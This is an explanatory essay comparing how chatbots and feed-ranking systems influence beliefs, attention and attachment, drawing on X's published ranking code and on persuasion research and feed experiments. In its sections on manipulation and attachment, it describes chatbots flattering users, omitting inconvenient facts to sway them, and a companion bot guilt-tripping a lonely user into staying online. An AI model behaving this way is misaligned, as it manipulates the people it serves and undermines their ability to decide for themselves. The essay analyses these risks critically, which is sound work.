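# How persuasive chatbots are, and how the harms of their influence compare with those of recommender systems

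## How recommender systems and chatbots work

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user. A chatbot is a product that replies to users in conversation using a large language model, a program that has learned to continue text from a vast number of examples. Both can change what people think and do. Social media companies have run recommender systems for well over a decade, and researchers have argued about their political and psychological effects for most of that time. Chatbots became widely used only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The two work quite differently, and much of the disagreement about their harms depends on how each one works.

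### From a pool of posts to a feed

A feed is the stream of posts or videos that a user scrolls through. The simplest kind shows posts from the accounts the user follows, newest first. Most large platforms instead use predictions to rank posts. The ranking system of X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest to describe because the company has published much of its code, first in 2023 and several times since.

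When a user opens X's "For You" timeline, the software first gathers candidate posts. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced this step through the 2025 version of the code and found that it gathers about 1,700 posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the software finds the rest through models of the user's interests and past interactions. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen, or flagged as unsafe by other software. Machine-learning models estimate how the user would react to each candidate, and the software sorts the posts by a score based on these estimates and finally adds advertisements.

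The 2026 version of X's model takes a user's likes, replies, profile visits, blocks, mutes and time spent, and estimates the probability of each action the user might take on a post, according to Heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a paper on authenticity and algorithmic filtering, compares this to actuarial work, because the prediction for one person is based on how similar people treated similar posts.

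A single score then combines the predictions. If p is the predicted probability of an action and w is the weight the platform gives to that action, the score of a post is

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

and the posts with the highest S go to the top. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out that this formula mixes two kinds of thing. The probabilities are forecasts, which can be right or wrong. The weights are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. In 2023 X gave a reply 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5; in August 2026 it published a set that cut the reply to 5. The same set gives 20 for copying a post's link, as Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, reported, and 0.004 for each expected second of viewing, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, one reader's walk through the code.

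Here are three invented posts, scored for one invented user with those August weights.

| Prediction | Weight | Friend's holiday photo | Stranger's angry post about a tax | Long recipe video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 0.5 | 30% | 8% | 5% |
| Chance of a reply | 5 | 2% | 9% | 1% |
| Chance of copying the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Expected seconds of viewing | 0.004 | 5 | 15 | 40 |
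| **Score** | | **0.29** | **0.63** | **0.44** |

The tax post ranks first, almost entirely because the user may well reply to it. The photo ranks last, even though it is by far the most likely to get a like. If X cut the weight of a reply from 5 to 1, and the user, the posts and the predictions stayed the same, the recipe would rank first with a score of 0.40, followed by the tax post with 0.27 and the photo with 0.21.

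Negative reactions count too, and heavily. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread that follows X's code releases, gives the August weight for tapping "not interested" as −43.2. A one per cent chance of that tap would take 0.43 off the tax post and drop it below the photo. (The weight multiplies a prediction about one viewer. It does not mean that each tap by anyone subtracts 43 points, a mistake that went round widely when the numbers came out.)

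*A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions per post in the production system, which then lowers some scores. A post from a stranger keeps only 75% of its score, and a second post by the same author keeps 62.5%. The weights also change. By early December 2026, on Mick's reading, the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had gone to −55.72. Any list of weights therefore goes out of date quickly, but every release since 2023 has kept the weighted sum.

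Li and Gao think the main problem is that the system adds the terms together, so a large chance of a quick like can make up for a tiny chance of a reply. They built a simulation of X's 2023 system and fitted it to posts from the 2024 US election. Changing the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure between posts linking to low-credibility and high-credibility sources, and sometimes widened it. Holding back any post with too few predicted replies and quotes did narrow it. They did not test this on live users, and the simulation treats every reply as thoughtful, which the tax post above gives some reason to doubt.

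Outsiders still know more about how recommender systems are structured than about their settings. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where X's running 2025 code depended on a model, list or value that the company had left out of its release, and the gaps were worst in filtering and ranking. Other large platforms have published less.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. After "For a headache you could take some", the token "ibuprofen" might get 40%, "paracetamol" 35% and "rest" 5%, with the remaining 20% spread over thousands of others. The software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A 300-word reply takes about 400 rounds. Because the model composes the reply as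 it goes, the same question can get differently worded answers, and an answer can fit a situation nobody has written about before. Many current models also generate intermediate working before the final answer, and many products let the model search the web and add what it finds to the text.

The model learns these probabilities in training. In the first phase, it learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. A model trained only this way is poor at conversation and may well continue a question with more questions. Developers then train it further, in a phase called post-training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) credits post-training with a growing share of recent improvements in what models can do.

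One standard form of post-training uses human ratings. People see two replies to the same message and mark the better one. From many such choices developers train a second model, the reward model, which gives any reply a number r. They fit the numbers so that

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

which means that a reply scoring one point above another should win about 73% of the time. The developers then adjust the chatbot's model until high-scoring replies become more probable. Ratings by other AI models and tasks with checkable answers now do part of this work. Training on approval is also one source of flattery in chatbots.

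Chatbots and feeds both rely on predictions of how people will react. A feed makes new predictions for each user at each visit. A chatbot's reward model is used during training and mostly reflects the tastes of hired raters, so those tastes are already part of the chatbot by the time someone types a question. A company could also train a chatbot on users' thumbs-up clicks or on how often they return, which would make it more like a feed.

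Two more things affect a chatbot's replies once a conversation starts. The first is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator (the company or person running the service) places before the user's words. The user normally does not see it. A travel firm might use it to keep the chatbot to hotels and flights. An experimenter can use it to make a model argue for a tax, or change a sentence to make the same model argue against it.

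Chatbots also use stored memories, because conversations do not change the model itself. Within a conversation, the model receives the whole exchange again at every round. To carry information between conversations, the product saves notes about the user (vegetarian, two children, recently divorced) or searches old chats, and adds the relevant pieces to the new input. All the model's information about a particular user is therefore text in its input, much of it in the user's own words.

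### Choosing words and composing them

A recommender system chooses among posts that other people have written. If nobody has posted an argument that would change a particular user's mind about a tax, the system can't show them one. A chatbot can write that argument itself and answer the user's objections as they come up. The posts in a feed also come from many people who disagree with one another, whereas one company's training and one operator's system prompt shape all of a chatbot's replies.

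The two also differ in the information they get about users. A recommender system might infer that a woman's marriage is in trouble because she lingers on videos about divorce, while she may tell a chatbot that her husband moved out on Sunday and explain why. Inference from behaviour is cruder than a direct account, which includes reasons and circumstances, but it can detect interests that people would never state.

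*A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) counts ChatGPT as a recommender, along with Facebook and Google Maps, because all of them suggest items or offer solutions. That definition suits a broad survey, but it obscures the difference between selecting a message and writing one. The products are also becoming more alike. X's 2025 code added Grok, a language model, to help label, moderate and rank posts, although a language model that ranks posts is still selecting from what other people wrote. Bekavac and Mayer quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, telling investors that his company was working on a similar merger of language models and recommender systems for Facebook and Instagram.

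### How many people use chatbots, and for what

OpenAI reported about 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026). By the middle of the year the number was about to pass one billion, according to leaked internal figures described in The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). Bengio and colleagues found that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably under 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people who keep using ChatGPT send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start.

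How much of this use is personal depends on what counts as personal. About 70% of the ChatGPT messages in OpenAI's 2025 study were unrelated to work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*. Nearly half of all messages were "asking", 40% were "doing", and the rest were "expressing", which OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) defines as sharing views or feelings without wanting information or action in return. Only 1.9% concerned relationships or personal reflection, and another 0.4% were games and role-play, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

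At 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% is still nearly 48 million. This probably undercounts sensitive use, because the study sorted messages by topic and counted a question about a worrying symptom as practical guidance. The figure is also a share of messages, so it doesn't show how many people ever have such a conversation. The data exclude apps built for companionship, where the share must be far higher. The broad pattern seems to have lasted. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that practical guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the most common uses in 2026.

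Political use is harder to estimate from these figures. OpenAI's main topics don't include politics, so questions about a candidate's record mostly count as seeking information, as do questions about train times.

### How researchers measure influence

If people who use a chatbot a lot favour a new road charge, the chatbot may have persuaded them, or they may favour it because they are younger and live in cities. Data on what people chose to do can seldom separate these explanations. Experiments avoid this problem through random assignment. Researchers might randomly assign 1,000 people to a chatbot that argues for the charge and another 1,000, the control group, to one that talks about pets. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so a later difference in opinion beyond sampling noise must come from the conversation.

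If support for the charge then averages 55 in the first group and 50 in the control group, on a scale from 0 to 100, the effect is 5 percentage points. Researchers use the same unit for shares of people, so a rise from 50% to 55% in the share who would vote for the charge is also 5 points. An average effect of 5 points could mean that everybody moved by 5 or that one person in ten moved by 50.

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers usually express results in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely answers are spread. If answers about the charge have an SD of 25 points, a shift of 5 points is 5/25, or 0.2 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move a person from the middle of the control group to about its 58th percentile.

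Outside the laboratory, many people ignore what researchers give them. Suppose 1,000 people get free access to the persuasive chatbot for a month, but only 400 open it. If those 400 shift their views by 5 points and the others don't change theirs, the average shift across all 1,000 is 2 points. This average is the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of assigning people to something, whether or not they use it. Dropping the 600 from the analysis would be a mistake, because the 400 chose to open the chatbot and may have been more open to the idea from the start. Dividing the 2 points by the 40% who took part gives the 5-point effect on those people, provided that the offer alone changed nobody's mind. A small intention-to-treat effect can therefore result from weak persuasion or from strong persuasion that reached few people.

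Feeds are hard to study with experiments because, as Pappalardo and colleagues note, people in the control group still live among people in the treated group. They see what their treated friends repost and hear what those friends now think, which can make the difference between the groups harder to detect. Experiments on feeds also generally need the platform's cooperation. Platforms test their own ranking on users all the time, but outside researchers see few of the results.

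## The difference between capturing attention and changing beliefs

A message can change what someone does only if the person comes across, notices and understands it. Even then they may disagree, forget it, or agree and do nothing. The American psychologist William McGuire broke this sequence into stages, and people who plan health campaigns still use his list. It is also useful for comparing recommender systems with chatbots, because recommender systems mostly affect the early stages, whereas chatbots can affect all of them.

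### From exposure to action

McGuire counted thirteen steps in persuasion, according to *Improving Health Literacy Responsiveness*, a study of brochures in doctors' waiting rooms. *Perceived communication effectiveness in implementation strategies* divides the process into reception and yielding. Reception covers exposure, attention, interest, understanding and learning. Yielding covers changing one's attitude, remembering the change, deciding, acting and keeping up the new behaviour.

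Some of the audience drops out at every stage. Suppose a health service puts a video about flu vaccination into 10,000 people's feeds. Half the people scroll past it. Of the 5,000 who watch, 4,000 follow the argument, 400 are persuaded by it, 200 still remember it in October, and 50 get a vaccination they would otherwise have skipped. None of these losses is surprising, but together they leave only 0.5% of the audience. *The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model* explains that the planners of VERB, a US campaign to get children to exercise, used McGuire's model to keep their expectations realistic.

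Kite, Gale and colleagues (2018) note in *From awareness to behaviour* that campaigns often rely on models like this one, but that researchers have rarely tested them. The stages also don't always happen in order. By the 1960s psychologists had found that what changed people's opinions, such as a credible speaker, often didn't help them remember the arguments. The stages are probably best treated as a list of ways a message can fail.

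The political scientist John Zaller drew on McGuire, among others, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He described people as receiving messages, accepting some of them, and then sampling from whatever is in their heads when asked for an opinion. People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they also reject more of the ones that clash with their existing leanings. According to *John Zaller's RAS Model*, this is because resistance requires enough background knowledge to notice the clash.

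These two tendencies pull in opposite directions. Take an argument from the party a voter usually opposes, with invented numbers:

| Voter's interest in politics | Chance of receiving the argument | Chance of accepting it once received | Chance of being moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| High | 90% | 10% | 9% |

The voters in the middle move most. The least interested would be easy to persuade, but the argument seldom gets to them.

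A chatbot could raise the chance of reception in the top row, because anyone who asks it about a tax will receive the answer and can ask for a simpler one if the first was confusing. If that chance rose to 90% and nothing else changed, the chance of being moved would go from 8% to 72%. A chatbot might also argue for the tax without mentioning which party wants it, which would remove the cue that a well-informed opponent relies on. However, these predictions come from a model that Zaller built to describe the influence of party leaders and the news media, and uninterested people may never ask a chatbot about taxes.

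Zaller later became less confident about the final step, from opinion to action. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012) cites work by the political scientist Gabriel Lenz, who found that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions on major issues but give those positions little weight when they choose whom to support. "They parrot the party line, but do not vote it," Zaller wrote. So a five-point shift in a survey may produce a much smaller shift in votes.

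### Either end without the other

Videos can capture a person's attention without persuading them of anything. For example, a man might watch two hours of videos about restoring old tractors every night, losing sleep and seeing less of his family, without changing any of his opinions. A woman might ask a chatbot whether her son's cold needs antibiotics and correct a mistaken belief within ten minutes, when she learns that antibiotics don't work on viruses. The man would appear to be at far greater risk than the woman if we measured total screen time, but a survey of beliefs would detect a change only in her.

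When a platform captures someone's attention, that person loses whatever they would otherwise have done with it. The economist Herbert Simon made this point in 1971, when he wrote that information consumes the attention of those who receive it. *Push and Pull* (Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent, 2024) turns this idea into a measurement. It defines "attentional agency" as the ability to direct one's attention according to one's own goals. A platform's "pull" is the value it delivers to a user divided by the most it could deliver, given its technology and what it knows about the user. If the best possible feed would be worth 10 to a user and the actual feed, with its advertisements, is worth 7, the pull is 0.7. "Push" is the matching figure for advertisers, campaigners and anyone else who wants to reach that user. Raising push often lowers pull because screen space is limited.

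Wojtowicz and colleagues infer what people value from how they behave. They acknowledge that this can't settle the case of the tractor videos, because a man who can't stop watching behaves the same way as one who is enjoying himself. They also point out that generative models can extract the useful facts from a web page and leave out the advertising, so a chatbot may well do better than a feed on their measure. But the measure covers only what people pay attention to. A chatbot could give users exactly the answers they wanted, get a pull close to 1, and still leave many of them with false beliefs.

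### Changing what people think about

Agenda-setting falls between holding attention and changing beliefs. A newspaper, a feed or a politician changes which issues people think about and consider important. This can matter even if nobody changes their view of any single issue because, as Zaller's book explains, people rarely have finished opinions. When asked for one, they put it together from the ideas that are most prominent at that moment. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the resulting opinion in his model as an average over those ideas.

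Suppose a voter would give her mayor 80 out of 100 on buses and 20 on crime. If both subjects come to mind equally easily, she rates the mayor at 50. Then her feed shows her burglary videos for a month, and crime now comes to mind three times as readily as buses. Her rating becomes

(3 × 20 + 1 × 80) / 4 = 35

Her rating of the mayor has dropped by 15 points, although her opinions of the mayor's record on buses and on crime haven't changed. Researchers often call this last step "priming" and reserve "agenda-setting" for the change in which issues seem important. The effect should fade if the burglary videos stop, because in Zaller's model ideas come to mind more easily when people have thought about them recently.

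Recommender systems can easily draw attention to some issues over others, even by accident. If burglary videos get more replies than videos about bus timetables, a feed ranked by replies will fill with burglaries. With a chatbot, the user normally picks the subject, but the chatbot still determines what the answer covers. If someone asks whether the mayor deserves another term, a reply with four paragraphs on crime and one line on buses can emphasize crime as much as a month of the feed, and the user may take those proportions as a fair summary of the mayor's record.

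### Reach, shift and duration

McGuire's long list can be cut down to three quantities:

average influence = share of people reached × average shift per person reached × part of the shift that lasts

Multiplying the first two gives the intention-to-treat effect at the time of the message, and the third allows for forgetting. This invented example compares a weak message in a feed that nearly everyone uses with a strong chatbot conversation that few people have.

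| | Message in a feed | Conversation with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share reached | 90% | 2% |
| Shift per person reached | 0.5 points | 10 points |
| Part left after three months | 40% | 40% |
| **Average influence on everyone** | **0.18 points** | **0.08 points** |

The conversation is twenty times as persuasive as the feed but has less than half the effect on the population, because it reaches far fewer people. The effects would be equal if the conversation reached 4.5% of people, and at 10% its effect would be more than double that of the feed. Two researchers can therefore agree on every experimental result and still disagree about the danger, if only one of them expects political conversations with chatbots to stay rare.

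Experiments usually measure best how a message affects people who are already paying attention to it. *Improving Health Literacy Responsiveness* criticizes studies of health messages for often putting the message in front of people, so that the researchers attract their attention rather than the message itself. Even when British pharmacies offered free leaflets, the share of people who took one ranged from 50% to 72%, and picking up a leaflet takes less effort than starting a conversation with a chatbot about tax policy.

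The formula assumes that reach and shift are independent, but the people who choose to argue with a chatbot about politics may be the hardest to persuade. It also covers only a single message, while the effects of many posts in a feed may partly cancel out and the effects of a chatbot's replies may add up. Finally, an average is the wrong measure of rare, severe harm. If a chatbot talks one user in 100,000 out of taking essential medicine, the average shift in opinion is close to zero, even though that user may be seriously harmed.

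### When influence becomes manipulation

A shift of ten points counts the same in the formula whether it came from a sound argument or a lie. Most people would say that the difference matters, and philosophers have tried to define it. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. "Covertly" means that the person isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. Persuasion openly offers reasons that the person can evaluate. Coercion is also open, but it works by taking options away.

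Defining manipulation as hidden influence leaves out some familiar cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss, yet most people still call them manipulative. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who use these tactics are trying to hide what they are doing and failing, but that seems unlikely of a teenager nagging for a new phone. Some other philosophers define manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, and others as a kind of trickery that gives people faulty beliefs, emotions or patterns of attention. The philosopher Michael Klenk thinks influence is manipulative if the influencer doesn't care whether the method shows people good reasons. His view suits software rather well, because it is hard to say what a chatbot intends but easier to say whether the company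 behind it took any care over how it influences people.

For example, a user might ask a chatbot for the best case for a road charge. The chatbot gives accurate evidence on traffic and air quality, mentions that some low-paid drivers would lose out, and explains why supporters favour the charge anyway. The user may end up ten points more favourable to the charge. This is persuasion under all of these definitions, however large the shift.

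Now suppose the chatbot leaves out the low-paid drivers because that fact might put the user off. Everything it says is still true. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, has a name for this, "rational manipulation", and sets five conditions for it:

- the persuader wants the other person to accept a claim;
- the persuader sincerely believes the claim and thinks it justified;
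- the persuader knows a true fact that the other person might count against it;
- the persuader deliberately holds that fact back, for fear that it would mislead;
- the other person has no compelling reason to expect this.

Breakey excuses leaving things out for lack of space, putting the best points first, and a salesperson's pitch, since customers know what salespeople are for. Lack of space and users' awareness do little to excuse the chatbot. It has all the space it needs, particularly in a long conversation. A user who asked it last week to explain a tax form will probably expect the same even-handed help today, unless the company discloses that it used a system prompt to make the chatbot take sides.

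The chatbot fits Breakey's second condition badly, because changing one word in the system prompt would make it argue against the charge just as fluently. Breakey allows that an argument that misses one of his conditions may still be wrong for the same reasons, and a persuader with no commitment to the claim seems worse than one who is sincerely trying to keep somebody from error. The omission is also a problem on the trickery account, because it steers the user's attention away from something relevant. A feed that buries one side of an issue could fail the same test, although it would be harder to show that anyone intended this.

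Companion apps, chatbots that play a friend or partner, are a harder case. Suppose a lonely user types that he is going to bed, and the chatbot replies that it will be miserable without him and begs him to stay. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a psychiatrist shows advertisements to people suspected of having depression at the hours when they are likely to feel worst. They consider this manipulative because the targeting is hidden. The begging isn't hidden, so it fits the account of manipulation as pressure more easily. It also fits the account of manipulation as trickery if the chatbot won't be miserable, since the user's guilt is then misplaced. He can't see whether the company trained the chatbot to beg because it keeps people online. But an appeal to loneliness need not be manipulation. If the chatbot told him that a walking group meets nearby on Thursdays and might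 be good company, it would appeal to the same loneliness but give him a reason he could consider later.

Susser and colleagues think manipulation does harm even when it leaves people better off, because it interferes with their ability to make their own decisions. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to them, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so any loss of autonomy needs separate evidence. The reply seems right on this point, since an experiment can show that a chatbot changed people's opinions without showing that they lost autonomy. Researchers could better test for that loss by telling people afterwards exactly how the chatbot had influenced them and asking whether they still stood by their new opinion.

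### Competing for attachment

Some critics think attention and belief are both too narrow. Zak Stein, founder of the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition, argues that chatbots compete for attachment, the bond that ties infants to their caregivers and later ties adults to friends and partners. The Center for Humane Technology, a US organisation that spent years campaigning against the "attention economy" of social media, has adopted his term for its successor, the "attachment economy". According to the Center's *Welcome to the Attachment Economy* (2026), social media companies turned people's focus into a product, and chatbot companies are doing the same with the capacity for human connection.

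The Center for Humane Technology's *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We’re Not Ready* contains the fullest version of Stein's argument. It distinguishes attention, which is "about where you focus", from attachment, which is "about who you are". Stein argues that people's mental health depends heavily on their closest relationships, where they learn to calm themselves and to check their view of the world against someone else's. A chatbot is always available, never tires of the user and rarely objects. Some users come to prefer it, put less into their friendships and families, and lose the correction that other people would have given them. Stein compares attention hacking to substance abuse and attachment hacking to a bad relationship. If that is right, simply taking the chatbot away is poor treatment, and the user will need time to grieve.

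He thinks the widely reported cases of delusion and suicide matter less in total than a milder, much more common preference for machines over people. Teddy bears don't worry him, since they never try to convince a child that they are real. He would like chatbots to be narrow and a little boring, and to leave praise to humans.

The evidence for all this is thin so far. Stein has studied dozens of cases, reading transcripts and interviewing people whose lives had been badly disrupted. Such cases can show that something terrible happened, and sometimes how, but not how common it is or what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot. People may turn to chatbots because they are already lonely. Stein also suggests that long conversations with a chatbot wear out the brain's system for reading other minds and can bring on something like psychosis, but this is a hypothesis. The Center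 for Humane Technology's *Attachment Hacking and the Rise of AI Psychosis* (2026) also calls therapy and companionship the number one use of AI. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's count, which put these uses at 1.9% of ChatGPT messages, even allowing for companion apps.

*The AI-mediated intimacy economy* (Bozdağ, 2025) describes a related market in somewhat more measured terms. In the "intimacy economy", people exchange personal and emotional data for experiences tailored to their psychological needs. They are trading information, whereas in Stein's account the bond itself is traded. Bozdağ also sees possible gains, for instance in healthcare, alongside the risk to genuine relationships.

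One objection to Stein is that his categories overlap. Experiments have found that feeds also change some beliefs, and people grow attached to the strangers they watch every day. Feeds can exploit feelings too. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements, but Susser and colleagues note that it didn't deny being able to. Chatbots also compete for people's time, like other phone apps. James Wilson, an AI ethicist quoted in TechRadar's *I looked into how AI chatbots respond to emotions*, uses the word "chatbait" for replies that end by offering to turn the answer into a song or take the conversation in a new direction.

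The objection weakens the neat division in which feeds capture attention and chatbots create attachment. It is less effective against the idea that attachment is a separate outcome, which either product might cause and researchers would have to measure separately. For example, two people might each spend an hour a day with the same chatbot, one fixing spreadsheets and the other describing her marriage. Their screen time would be identical, and the chatbot might not have changed either person's beliefs. But if the company withdrew it, the first would be annoyed, while the second might feel that she had lost the only one who knew what was going on.

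Attachment could also raise every term in the influence formula. A user who is attached to a chatbot comes back more often and sees more of its messages. She may also trust it more, which would increase the shift in her beliefs, and hear the same view again the next week, which would help that shift last. The company need not have a political or commercial aim when the attachment forms, and could develop one later, when users are already attached.

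## What feed experiments have found

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta let a group of academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports one in which some users got a feed in date order for three months while others kept the usual ranked feed.

Users whose feeds were in date order spent much less time on both platforms, and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw fewer insults and slurs, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, positions on issues, or affective polarisation (dislike of people who support the other party). Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report in *The Prosocial Ranking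 Challenge* that other experiments in the project, which limited reshared posts or showed people less from sources that shared their politics, also had no detectable effect on political attitudes.

The provisional conclusion was that ranking had no measurable direct effect on people's politics, according to the philosopher Belén Laspra in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). However, the experiment tested only the effect of taking away a ranked feed people already had, and they may well keep the opinions they formed while using it.

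### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Researchers could test the other direction on X, because in 2023 its users could choose between the ranked "For You" tab and a "Following" tab in date order. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, worked without X's help and paid American users to stay on one tab, chosen at random, for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 (24%) had been using date order beforehand and 3,759 (76%) had been using the ranked feed. The study measures the effect of switching the algorithm on for the first group and off for the second.

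| Outcome | Effect of switching on (pp) | Effect of switching off (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shares Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thinks the criminal investigations of Donald Trump are unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

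All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. Gauthier and colleagues also combined the survey questions into broader measures. Switching on raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved an index of views on policy and current events by 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. The shift in views would take a person from the middle of the control group to about its 55th percentile. The data are compatible with a shift of anywhere from 0.04 to 0.21 SD, so its direction is much clearer than its size. Switching off moved the index by only 0.02 SD, also in a conservative direction. If the algorithm's influence ended when people stopped using it, the index should have moved about 0.12 SD the other way.

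A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see on each tab. The average post had about 13,200 likes in the ranked feed and 2,800 in the date-order feed. News organisations supplied 27% of the posts in date order but 11% in the ranked feed, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. The share of conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1%, and that of liberal posts from 32% to 33%. Political posts in the ranked feed were still mostly liberal, which isn't surprising, since more than twice as many participants were Democrats as Republicans. But they were less liberal overall than those in the date-order feed, which participants had put together themselves.

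Gauthier and colleagues think the two experiments came out differently because people who leave the ranked feed still follow the accounts they found there. Suppose a woman who has always used date order switches to the ranked feed, which shows her a post by a conservative activist she has never heard of. She likes it and follows him. If she later goes back to date order, she will no longer get the algorithm's suggestions, but she will still see his posts.

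The data fit this explanation. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, while those who switched it off kept following much the same accounts. After the seven weeks, the date-order feeds of people who had switched it on contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who hadn't. But the samples are small, because only some participants shared their account names or ran the extension. The rise of 3.7 percentage points in the share of people following a conservative account amounts to about ten people in a group of 270.

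The two experiments may also have had different results because the people who started on date order had chosen to leave the default, and so may react to a ranked feed differently from everyone else. They were a little older and better educated, and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for these differences didn't remove the gap between the results, but Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out unmeasured differences, such as a stronger wish for control.

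Whichever explanation is right, the X study limits what anyone can conclude from the Meta result. Switching the ranked feed off had no political effect on X, just as on Facebook and Instagram, but switching it on did. The Meta studies tested only switching it off, so they can't rule out that ranking influenced Facebook users at some point. The X study doesn't show that it did, because the platform, year and available posts were different. An equivalent test on Facebook would need users who aren't yet used to a ranked feed, and they are now hard to find.

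Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, although the sample was too small to be sure. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the effect seemed to come from amplifying engaging posts, which happened to be conservative in that setting, rather than from direct persuasion. If he is right, a platform where the most engaging activists were on the left could push people leftwards.

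Laspra cites a Pew survey in which 21% of American adults said they used X. If all of them had moved by 0.12 SD, the average shift across all adults would be about 0.025 SD. That probably overestimates direct influence, since the study recruited only active users, but it leaves out anything that journalists and politicians pick up on X and pass on to everyone else.

### Changing what the ranking favours

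Switching from a ranked feed to date order changes many things at once, and some of their effects may cancel out. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one thing in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. In the summer of 2024, they had 1,256 X users install a browser extension that intercepted the "For You" feed and passed it to a language model. The model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that expressed at least four of the eight counted as polarising. About a tenth of what participants normally saw met this threshold.

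After three days of ordinary use, the extension began to rearrange some people's feeds. In one experiment it moved polarising posts far down the page, and in a parallel experiment it added more of them from other participants' feeds. A week later, everyone rated their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100. People who had seen fewer polarising posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder.

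Each estimate is uncertain by itself because its margin of error runs almost to zero, but the two are nearly equal in size and opposite in direction, which makes both more credible. Most participants also said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Piccardi and colleagues compare the shifts to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. That comparison gives a useful sense of their size, but the final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, and nobody knows how much of the change remained a month later.

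The emotional effects seem to have been brief. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer polarising posts reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale. People who saw more of these posts reported increases of similar size. When the researchers later asked about the week as a whole, they found no significant difference. They also found no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent on X, although a larger study might have detected a small one.

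Stray and colleagues tested whether a better feed could work for longer and on more than one platform. Their extension changed the desktop versions of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. The 9,386 participants either kept the normal ranking or got one of five alternatives, three of them chosen through a competition among researchers:

- moving up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning;
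- doing the same while moving down insults, outrage and similar material;
- replacing political posts with ones that went against stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans;
- replacing political posts with ones that a language model expected people in both parties to value;
- adding news from 95 credible sources of varied politics, on topics that suited the user.

Taken together, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees. Part of this came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party, which may not be what everyone who wants less polarisation hopes for. The estimated effect of each ranking was a reduction, but only two were individually significant: adding news (0.044 SD), and moving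 constructive posts up and hostile ones down (0.042 SD).

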